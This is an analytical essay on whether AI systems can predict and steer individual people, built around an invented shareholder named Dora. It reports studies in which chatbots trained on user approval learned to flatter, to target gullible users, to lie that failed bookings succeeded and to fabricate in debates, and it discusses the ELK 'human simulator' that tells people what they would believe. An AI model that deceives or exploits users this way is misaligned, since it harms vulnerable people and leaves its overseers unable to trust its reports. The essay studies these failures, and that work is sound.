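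An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour. A LessWrong discussion, *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, includes the objection that a flawed reward does not by itself determine what a system learns, because training strengthens whichever internal processes led to the rewards the system actually received. If the news app never shows an alarming story, it never receives the reward for the extra clicks. Whether systems find such strategies is therefore an empirical question.

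Companies train chatbots on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's reply, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Meta then used the scores as part of the reward in training the chatbot. In live tests, a version that gave the scores a small weight got 9.7% more hearts, and one that gave them a larger weight got 28% more.

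The researchers report that the chatbot became more "positive and bubbly", and that its scores for helpfulness and safety fell as hearts counted for more. When hearts counted for too much, it learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". This is the problem with searching for whatever scores highest on p̂, since users who liked warm goodbyes presumably didn't want one after every exchange. The heart predictor is a population model that also takes in up to ten turns of the current conversation. The tests don't show that anyone's beliefs changed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots trained for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists finding principled ways to detect this kind of reward exploitation as an unsolved problem.

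### Picking out the susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate if training rewarded it for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

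In the four settings, users discussed personal problems such as gambling, asked whether to try something risky for the first time, asked political questions, or tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It encouraged gambling, left out the dangers of risky choices, agreed with extreme political opinions and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

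So far every user had rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with a problem. The researchers then divided users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging their bad habits, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model also saw a short background note on each user, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their bad habits and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

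The model had to be selective to raise its average rating. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lose the model 2.88 points per user on average (0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3), while encouraging only the gameable users would gain it 0.06. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company might see little change in its average ratings while the model seriously harmed a few people.

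The model could target these users without understanding why they were susceptible. In a follow-up, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them only by favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. What the model learned from the colours was enough to do harm, although it is much like Conant and Ashby's h, a table that matches each kind of user to a kind of reply.

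Another follow-up removed all the clues, so both groups opened the conversation identically and differed only in how they answered the model. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. It had learned to identify gameable users during the conversation, though not very accurately.

Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and when only 2% of users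 were gameable, the model's scores were no different from before training.

These results show that training can find and exploit an existing weakness, but not how many real people have one. All the users were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward the harmful replies. We also learn little from the experiment about cases like anxious Dora's, where a system first creates the weakness. Williams and colleagues call what they found feedback gaming, because the model only exploited tendencies users already had. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, where changing a user should bring more reward, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

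Later work supports the general pattern, again mostly in simulation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two language models only for shifting a listener's belief in debates built from Old Bailey material. The models' use of strategies the paper classes as misaligned rose by more than 25%, and they made over four times as many fabrications per game. The paper acknowledges that some fabrications may have been honest errors, but the reward did not discourage fabrication.

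*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) shows that when a system was rewarded only for the length of the user's messages in simulated supportive conversations, it drew out distress and rumination. Someone who is upset often has a lot to say. A company could easily choose this reward in good faith, as a sign that users feel able to open up.

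### Answering with what a person would believe

A machine can also come to model a person because that person judges its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that predicts what cameras will show and plans actions that lead to good-looking footage. One of its plans might involve tampering with the cameras. The AI's internal predictions could then include a thief taking a diamond, although the footage still shows the diamond in place.

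Its developers try to get at this knowledge by training a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI has predicted. They train it on situations simple enough for a person to work out the right answer. One kind of reporter translates this knowledge into plain language. Another kind, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that. Both get every training question right, because the person is right in simple situations. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, in which case the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

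Suppose the company trains Dora's assistant on her ratings of its answers about contracts, using only clauses that she can check. She then asks whether the buyer's contract contains anything harmful to her. A direct translator would mention the clause that its own analysis had flagged. A human simulator would predict that Dora would see nothing wrong with the clause, and would tell her that the contract is fine. To do this, it needs a model of Dora, which nobody set out to build. This is not clearly manipulation, because the assistant might not be trying to get her signature. But its answer would leave her believing that the contract is harmless, even though she had asked the assistant to check.

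It is hard to design training that rules this out. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its *Eliciting latent knowledge*, responds to proposals for doing so. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator's answers would depend less on it. The paper replies that a human simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit what the person sees. It would then pass the test without reporting what the AI knows. In some cases the human simulator may also be simpler and faster than a direct translator, so a preference for simple programs would favour it.

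This is a thought experiment, and no one knows how often real training produces human simulators. The booking setting in the study by Williams and colleagues has the same structure, because customers could not see that the tool had failed, and a convincing lie earned the same rating as a successful booking. But the model could have learned to lie by trying it and getting good ratings, without working out what any customer believed.

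### Steering by trial and error

That possibility is the main objection to the idea that steering requires a model. A bandit algorithm tries several options, records how well each one works and gradually settles on the best. A shop can use one to choose between two email subject lines without representing anything about its customers' minds. Richens and colleagues support the objection by proving that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its very next action while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent only has to identify the best action, which doesn't require estimating how likely that action is to work.

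Simple steering, one step at a time, needs hardly any model of the person. The Uber message to drivers is an example. The broad definition of a model covers anything learned that helps to predict a person, so even a bandit algorithm's record of click rates counts as a minimal model, but calling it a model of anyone's mind would be misleading.

Trial and error is far less practical when the target is one person. By the usual statistical standards, a program needs to send each of two messages about 8,000 times to tell a 5% success rate from a 6% one. A large retailer can do that in an afternoon, but Dora would stop reading long before the program finished. Sequences of messages make the problem worse, since ten possible messages on each of five evenings give 100,000 possible campaigns. The buyer gets one attempt, and the only result he cares about comes at the end of it.

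The company therefore has to run its trials on someone or something other than Dora. It could use a population model, testing its messages on thousands of other small shareholders and assuming that she resembles them. Or it could practise on a simulation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a program that predicts how users will engage with content and another system that trains on those predictions. After one stage of training, the simulator's predictions were right just under 70% of the time, averaged over five measures of engagement. Researchers have also let steering programs practise on networks that imitate human choices before trying them on real people.

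## Can a person be controlled by someone who can predict them?

Even if the company's model of Dora were perfect, so that p̂ always equalled the true chance that she signs, it might return a number close to zero for every message the program could write. The buyer would then know that Dora almost certainly wouldn't sign, but he would have no message likely to change her mind. A prediction gives him control only if some message he can send would get the result he wants and he can find that message. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have raised other doubts about the step from prediction to control, some much easier to answer than others.

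### Telling people what they will do

Suppose a scientist uses a complete description of Dora's brain to predict that she will refuse the buyer, and tells her so. If she believes him, her brain contains a new belief and no longer matches his description. His forecast may be out of date, so she isn't bound to accept it. He could correct it for the effect of telling her, but the corrected forecast would be about a Dora who believes it, so she could make it irrelevant by not believing it.

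Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, argued that a person who hears a prediction of their own choice is not bound by it. His argument doesn't depend on any gap in the laws of nature. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), MacKay set out to discuss how scientists can study the brain as they study the heart or the lungs.

MacKay's argument concerns what the chooser can believe. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that in some cases the predictor can't even reach a correct forecast. He imagined a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any of the options, and called such a person "contrapredictive". Such a person can defy a forecast without hearing it. When an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result.

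Scriven's contrarian also has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. If it implies that she will sign, she refuses, and if it implies that she will refuse, she signs. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or none at all, so keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He thought an observer could still explain the choice afterwards.

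*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) identified a gap in the proof. To forecast the contrarian, the predictor has to work through her reasoning, which includes her attempt to copy his. To copy his, she has to work through his attempt to forecast her. Suppose, to simplify, that each can finish only by calculating for at least one step longer than the other. Then they can't both finish. If the predictor finishes and she doesn't, his forecast is correct. Otherwise, he can only guess.

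Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the contrarian could both finish their calculations, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They saw no reason to accept it. Without it, the argument shows only that for any given predictor there could be someone who escapes him, not that anyone could escape every predictor. They also considered a contrarian with no limit on how much she can calculate, and replied that she might have to calculate forever, which nobody can do even in principle.

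Dora is at a disadvantage because the company has far more computing power than she does and doesn't show her p̂ or the program that produced it. Disclosure is a problem for an economist who has to publish a forecast, but a manipulator can keep his forecast secret. Scriven himself advises a predictor with secret information to save it for a large prize, because acting on it may reveal that he has it. The buyer, who wants only one signature, could easily follow that advice.

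A person can always make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin, as Scriven points out, but this would be a poor defence for Dora, who wants to keep her share. If she would otherwise have refused, tossing a coin raises the buyer's chances from zero to one half. She wants to decide for her own reasons, which may be quite easy to predict.

Some people comply rather than rebel when they learn that a machine is predicting them. In experiments reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take a guaranteed dollar plus whatever was in a second box, or take only the second box. Some were told that an AI system's prediction of their choice would determine the second box's contents, and others that a random wheel would. In the AI groups, 42% to 45% gave up the dollar. The odds of doing so were 3.39 times as high as in the wheel group, which implies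 that roughly 18% of that group gave it up.

Philosophers disagree about what to do when a good predictor has already filled the box, so giving up the dollar isn't necessarily a mistake. Either way, the participants changed their behaviour because of what they believed about the machine. Letting them interact with the system beforehand made little difference (42%, against 45% without it). A buyer who merely claimed to have a model of Dora might therefore gain some of the influence a real model would give him, so his influence over her would be no evidence of how good his model was.

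### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Some forecasts remain correct when the forecaster announces them. Write R(p) for the chance that Dora signs after hearing that her chance of signing is p, and suppose that she is mildly contrary:

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

If the buyer announces 0.5, Dora's chance becomes 0.65, so his prediction is wrong. If he announces 0.6, her chance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so his prediction is right. He could find this number without solving the equation if he had enough people like Dora to practise on. If he announces 0.5 to the first group and then announces each group's result to the next, the results are 0.65, 0.575, 0.6125 and so on, approaching 0.6.

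A strict contrarian signs if the forecast chance that she will sign is below one half, and refuses otherwise. No forecast is correct for her, because any number below one half makes her chance of signing 1 and any other number makes it 0.

Simon (1954), writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing mainly about market prices, showed when a correct public forecast must exist. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. A correct forecast must exist if the quantity stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. For a single probability, a graph shows why. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so an unbroken curve between them must meet the diagonal line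 where the response equals the forecast. The strict contrarian's curve jumps across that line without touching it.

Scriven objected that such jumps are plausible in ordinary elections. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters back her only to show some support and will switch if a forecast says she will win. If the forecast puts her above 50%, she gets 47%, and if it puts her below 50%, she gets 52%, so neither forecast can be right. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) also found limits to the earlier results. In its model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

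Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose Dora ignores half of all forecasts, and signs with probability 0.5 when she ignores one. The correct forecast is then 0.56 instead of 0.6.

A manipulator, however, doesn't need to announce a correct forecast. With Dora's original R, the buyer gets a signature 60% of the time if he gives her the honest forecast, and 90% of the time if he tells her that she will certainly refuse. The strict contrarian is even easier to control, because she signs whenever he tells her that she won't. So the person whose choice is hardest to predict correctly to her face is the easiest to control, provided that she hears the forecast and the buyer knows how she reacts to it.

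False forecasts can also work on people who like to do what others are doing. Palacio-Vera calls them "trackers" and gives a bank run as an example of what they can cause. A forecaster who knows exactly how much trackers will believe him can announce a false forecast in public while correctly predicting the outcome in private. The buyer might tell Dora that her brother is about to sell, and tell her brother the same about her. If each will sell only when the other does, both may sign, as the buyer privately expected.

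Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses tools from machine learning to prove that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, even when the forecasts change the outcomes and the response jumps. Calibrated means roughly that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The forecaster has to observe how people react to earlier forecasts, and may choose forecasts partly at random. With the strict contrarian, the forecaster could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. She then signs half the time, which matches his average forecast. But each forecast is off by about one half, so he has learned nothing useful about any particular choice.

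Perdomo uses this kind of failure to argue that calibration is too weak a goal. A forecaster can sometimes score better by steering people. If someone is so suggestible that she signs with exactly the probability she hears, a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster can't say whether she will sign. If he announces 1, she signs and he is right every time. A company that rewarded a program only for accurate forecasts could therefore end up rewarding it for making people more predictable, much as the news app got more clicks by making Dora anxious.

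### Knowing what she will do and knowing what would change it

So far the buyer has known how Dora would respond to anything he told her. He may not know this even if he can forecast her behaviour very well. Forecasting means estimating the chance that she signs, given everything he has observed. To steer her, he has to compare her chance of signing if he sends a message with her chance if he doesn't. The difference is the message's causal effect.

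Past records can make an ineffective message look powerful. Suppose the company has data on 200 owners of small family firms, half of whom received a letter from a broker, and that brokers mostly wrote to owners who had already asked what their shares were worth.

| Owners | Signed after the letter | Signed without the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Already interested | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
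| Not interested | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 (58%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

A program given only the list of who received the letter would correctly predict more signatures from those owners. It would also do well on new data, as long as brokers kept choosing recipients the same way. But the letter had no effect on anyone, so sending one to Dora would achieve nothing. Here the company could discover this by separating the interested owners from the others, but in practice it may not have recorded who was interested.

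Dora's history has the same weakness. If she usually agrees to things after her accountant writes, this may be because he persuades her, or because he writes only when there is something sensible to agree to. Twelve years of messages could fit both explanations equally well. The difference matters a great deal to a buyer considering imitating the accountant.

The usual solution is to experiment by choosing at random who gets a message. That removes the difference between the groups, but it gives only an average effect. Suppose half the owners sign in the group that gets the note, and half sign in the group that doesn't. The note may have no effect on anybody, or it may win over half the owners and put off the other half, who would have signed without it. The totals would be the same in both cases, and nobody can both get the note and not get it on the same evening. Dividing the owners by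 age or debts narrows the possibilities but doesn't show how the note would affect a particular owner.

This objection is serious but has limits. Dora makes many small decisions, and the assistant could randomly vary the timing or wording of unimportant messages to learn what influences her. It would still have to assume that she decides about the bakery the same way she decides about lunch. The buyer also wouldn't need to know what causes her to decide as she does if he only needed to pick a victim, as Nathan does in *Ex Machina*. Even then, the person most likely to sign may be someone who would have signed anyway.

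### The message that looks best

Suppose the company has run good experiments and can estimate the causal effect of every message, with some error. When it picks the message with the highest estimated effect, it will tend to pick one whose effect it has overestimated.

Let the program write 1,000 messages. Their true effects on the chance that Dora signs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so most of them do very little and about half do some harm to the buyer's cause. The model's estimate of each effect carries an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of

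√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 points

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning message appears to be worth 3.24 × 2.24, or about 7.2 points. But only a fifth of the variance in the estimates (1 out of 1 + 4) comes from real differences between messages. On average, only a fifth of the winner's apparent advantage is therefore real, or about 1.4 points.

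The same arithmetic gives the results of other searches:

| Search | Best message looks worth | It delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, no error | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 messages, error of 2 points | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 messages, error of 2 points | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 messages, average of two models with independent errors | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 messages, of which 50 are odd and have an error of 10 points | about 23 | 0.2 |

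The search still helps the buyer in every row, because a message picked at random would have no effect on average. Searching a million messages works better than searching a thousand, though the winning message falls short of its predicted effect by 8.7 points instead of 5.8. A buyer who understands this can expect less of the winner or check it with a second model. The second model helps much less if both models learned from the same messages and make the same mistakes.

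The last row is probably the most realistic danger for him, because the search is likely to pick an unusual message, the kind that models predict badly. In this example, 50 strange messages are enough to ruin a search that also includes 950 ordinary ones. The figures also assume that strange messages are no worse than others on average. If they tend to make Dora suspicious, the chosen message could easily do worse than sending nothing. Researchers have measured a gap between simulated and real subjects, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside invented examples.

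### People who are on their guard

The calculation assumed the size of the true effects. If no message can move Dora by more than a point or two, even a perfect model will be of little use for manipulating her. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people guard against being misled, which is a reason to expect small effects.

Dora could use such a guard. She can check a claim about falling sales against what she sees in the shop. She can ask what the sender stands to gain and whether people like him have been right before. She can also discuss the offer with her brother, who might notice something wrong. The buyer's model may represent all these habits accurately and correctly predict that each message will fail. Experiments have measured a small gain from personalisation, which is at least consistent with people being hard to persuade.

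But this kind of guard works best against false claims from people with an obvious interest, whereas the timed note is true and comes from an assistant Dora has trusted for years. She would have to suspect its timing, and she has no other evening to compare it with. A good model of Dora could also help the buyer find out which checks she skips when tired. If she distrusted everything in response, she would be safe from the note but would also ignore her accountant's good advice.

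An average may also hide large differences in how well people resist manipulation, like the differences between simulated users that the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to exploit. If real people differ as much, a machine could do serious harm by finding the few who are easy to mislead, even if most people aren't. We can't tell from evidence about people in general whether Dora is one of those few.

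### Copies as a threat

A manipulator could also use copies of a person as a threat, without predicting anything, as in a thought experiment that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The manipulator would have to tell the person about the threat, since it can't work on someone who doesn't know about it.

In a version of the threat adapted to Dora, the assistant tells her that it has made 1,000 conscious copies of her, all with her memories and all reading the same words. It says that any copy that refuses to sign will suffer terribly, then asks how she knows that she is the real Dora. If she is the real Dora, she can refuse safely, and she would lose the bakery by signing. If she is a copy, she has no bakery to lose by signing, but she will suffer terribly if she refuses.

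If Dora believes the assistant completely, she thinks 1,001 Doras are facing this choice and only one is the original. She can't tell from her experience which one she is. If she treats each possibility as equally likely, her chance of being a copy is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. She may then sign because she fears for herself, even though the original had nothing to fear.

Now suppose she gives the assistant's story only a 1% chance of being true. One method is to judge how likely the story is, and then which person in it she would be. This makes her chance of being a copy just under 1%. Another method gives more weight to possibilities that contain more people in her position. The story then gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001, or about 10, against 0.99 for the ordinary world with one Dora, so her chance of being a copy rises to about 91%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

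The second method seems to let the assistant frighten Dora more just by claiming more copies. She could reply that larger claims deserve less belief. If she halves her confidence in the story each time the number doubles, the extra copies make almost no difference.

She could also question whether the copies would be like her. The argument works only if they have experiences and can't tell themselves from the original. A digital twin that predicts her replies from twelve years of messages might meet neither condition, however accurate it is. Remembering something she has never written down wouldn't quite prove that she is the original, since a copy might have a false memory and feel just as sure of it. But she would have no reason to think the company could make such a copy from her messages.

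## How closely machines can copy an individual

The company in Dora's case has twelve years of her messages, but they help the buyer only if a machine can make accurate predictions from them. When researchers compare machines' answers with people's, some results look impressive and others are barely better than guessing what the average person would say. The studies use different kinds of questions and different scoring methods.

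### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made copies of 1,052 Americans. A program interviewed each person by voice for two hours about their life and their views on current issues. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. They didn't retrain the model, so the transcript was its only information about that person.

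Participants and copies both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The copies gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, where random guessing would manage 27%. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again, and they matched their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy divides the first of these figures by the second:

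normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The copies matched the participants' answers on about 122 of the 177 questions, while the participants repeated about 144 of their own answers when asked again. The 85% figure is the ratio of those two numbers, not the share of questions the copies got right.

Dividing a copy's accuracy by Dora's own consistency makes some sense, because no copy can predict which answer she will give to a question she answers differently from one week to the next. But the resulting score can exceed 1. Suppose that on a random 80% of days Dora says most people can be trusted, and on the rest she says they can't. Her answers on two different days match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A copy that always gives her usual answer matches her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. A copy that scores 0.85 may therefore be further from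 the best possible copy than it sounds.

Copies that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 102 correct answers, so the interview added roughly 20. The copies kept most of that gain when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, scoring 0.79. They scored 0.83 with bullet-point summaries in place of the transcripts, so they relied mainly on the content of the interviews and very little on the wording. If the same holds for Dora's messages, the company would learn more from the facts and opinions in them than from her style.

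*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research proposal on personality clones, points out that these results concern recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, and don't show that a copy could pass for the person in conversation. That matters little to the buyer, who only wants to predict Dora. A more serious problem for him is that surveys record what people say they think, rather than how they act. Park and colleagues also had participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In those games, copies built from interviews were not significantly more accurate than copies built from a few demographic facts.

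### High agreement with little individuality

A copy can give the same answers as a person most of the time and still miss what makes that person different. In the invented table below, five owners of small firms answer five questions. The generic copy has no information about the owners and always gives the most common answer to each question.

| Question | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dora | Emil | Generic copy |
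|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust your bank? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you save every month? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you hate owing money? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would you sell your share at a fair price? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do you vote in local elections? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement with the generic copy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | |

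If these people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the generic copy has a normalised accuracy of 0.89. But it describes all five identically, and it is wrong about the one thing the buyer wants to know about Dora. A copy that got only three of her answers right would be more useful to him if one of those was her answer about her share.

Something similar happened with real data when Park and colleagues trained an openly available language model on participants' own responses for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports*, a 2026 revision of their paper. The model predicted choices in the money games with an average error of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28) and close to the participants' own consistency (0.21), but the model achieved it by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

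For a given question, correlation across people measures whether those who answer higher than others also have copies that answer higher, so copies that all give the same answer get no credit. But correlation doesn't measure how close each copy's answer is to the person's. For example, if two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7, copies that answer 3 and 5 put them in the right order. Yet each copy is off by one point, the same average error as if both had answered 3. A manipulator could use such copies to choose between two victims, but couldn't rely on them to learn how either one feels.

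### Twins in unfamiliar studies

The broadest public test of digital twins uses both measures. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and susceptibility to common biases. The researchers made a twin of each person by giving that person's answers to a language model, GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and had the twins do them too. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers registered the studies and outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

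Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The last column below converts the correlations into the chance of putting two random people in the right order, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation | Right order |
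|---|---|---|---|
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55% |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53% |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50% |

Giving the model the full record instead of 14 demographic facts did not improve its accuracy by a statistically significant amount. It slightly raised the correlation with people's answers, which remained weak. (Even with no personal information, the model's answers correlate a little with people's because some participants saw different versions of a question.) Some outcomes had better results than the average. For people's sense of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, though accuracy hardly changed.

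Peng and colleagues describe five distortions that may explain the poor results. First, the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answer was closer to that of the model with no personal information than to that of its own human. Second, the twins' answers were stereotyped, in that they were closer still to those of copies with only demographic facts. Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. Fourth, their answers had an ideological slant, showing more trust in other people than their humans' answers did, and less objection to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.

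The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, probably matters most to a manipulator. The twins correctly answered factual questions that people often got wrong, and they didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. If a copy of Dora lacks her weaknesses, the buyer can't use it to find them. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text.

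Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

The revision by Park and colleagues reports more encouraging results for building twins. It uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and combines the interviews with survey answers. In a test on 200 participants, copies given only demographic facts agreed with a generic copy 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues would expect. Adding the interview and survey lowered agreement with the generic copy to 64% and raised agreement with the person to 73%. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

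The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably explain more. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers partly from other survey answers, whereas Peng and colleagues used studies that often had little to do with the twins' data. Even with the newer model, richer records did not improve predictions in the money games, where the copies were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. The buyer's problem resembles the games more than the survey, since Dora has to decide what to do with something valuable. But the buyer has records of real decisions she has made, which neither group of researchers used.

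### Learning from choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which some 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw, and which option they picked. The researchers trained the model only to predict the choices, and named it Centaur.

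Centaur's developers tested it on the 10% of participants they had kept out of its training. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and psychologists' models designed for the particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's actual choice. Centaur also did better than ordinary Llama on experiments that were not in its training, including some on logical reasoning. Earlier researchers had trained small recurrent networks to imitate people in a single task, as Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) did in *Models that learn how humans learn*.

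Centaur is a population model that adapts to an individual only through that person's earlier choices in the same session. The group's later study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested whether adding facts about the person improved predictions, using records of 208,021 participants. Adding the available information on each person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results had almost no effect on predictions, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Perhaps the earlier choices had already supplied whatever those facts could add. The facts were also much less detailed than a two-hour interview.

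The 2026 study also found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The effect is modest, but in one family of models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.16 over four generations. So the assistant that writes to Dora may not be the best model for predicting her.

A model like Centaur doesn't have to be large. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) matched their own reproduction of Centaur on new participants using a model less than a hundredth of its size. On unfamiliar experiments, which were much harder, only three of their fourteen trained models beat the best ordinary language model in the study. Cheap computing would therefore let many companies predict choices in situations where they already have plenty of data, but it wouldn't help them much elsewhere.

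### Predicting one step and simulating many

Critics of Centaur have questioned whether it can stand in for a person over a whole series of choices. Suppose someone picks the left button 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right button 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but only because it sees each of the person's real choices before predicting the next. If it started with the left button and played by itself, it would never switch to the right.

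Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself in a task where the better option switched halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Ordinary Llama behaved more like the simulated learner used as the benchmark, although Centaur was better at predicting that learner's next choice. Centaur also had trouble with a card-sorting test it had not trained on, often sticking to a rule after it had changed.

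Results differ for another task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. In the original paper, Centaur playing alone earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The two studies looked at different statistics, so both findings may be correct, but matching people's average earnings is an easy test to pass.

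To rehearse a campaign, the buyer needs a model that works by itself. To choose the third message, his program has to use the copy's invented replies to the first two, since the real Dora hasn't replied yet. A mistake in the first reply will affect everything after it.

Oh and Gobet used their smaller models to test whether Centaur merely continues patterns in a person's earlier choices. They kept the layout of the transcripts and the participants' choices, but replaced what participants saw, and the feedback they got, with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance. The models' accuracy therefore depends on the information participants had, not on past choices alone, which is a reason to take the models' predictions more seriously.

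### Facts inferred from ordinary writing

Dora never sat for an interview or took part in an experiment, but her messages contain clues about her. In an invented example, she complains about the price of flour, mentions a bus route and jokes about a school friend's fiftieth birthday. Anyone who reads all three can guess her trade, her town and her age.

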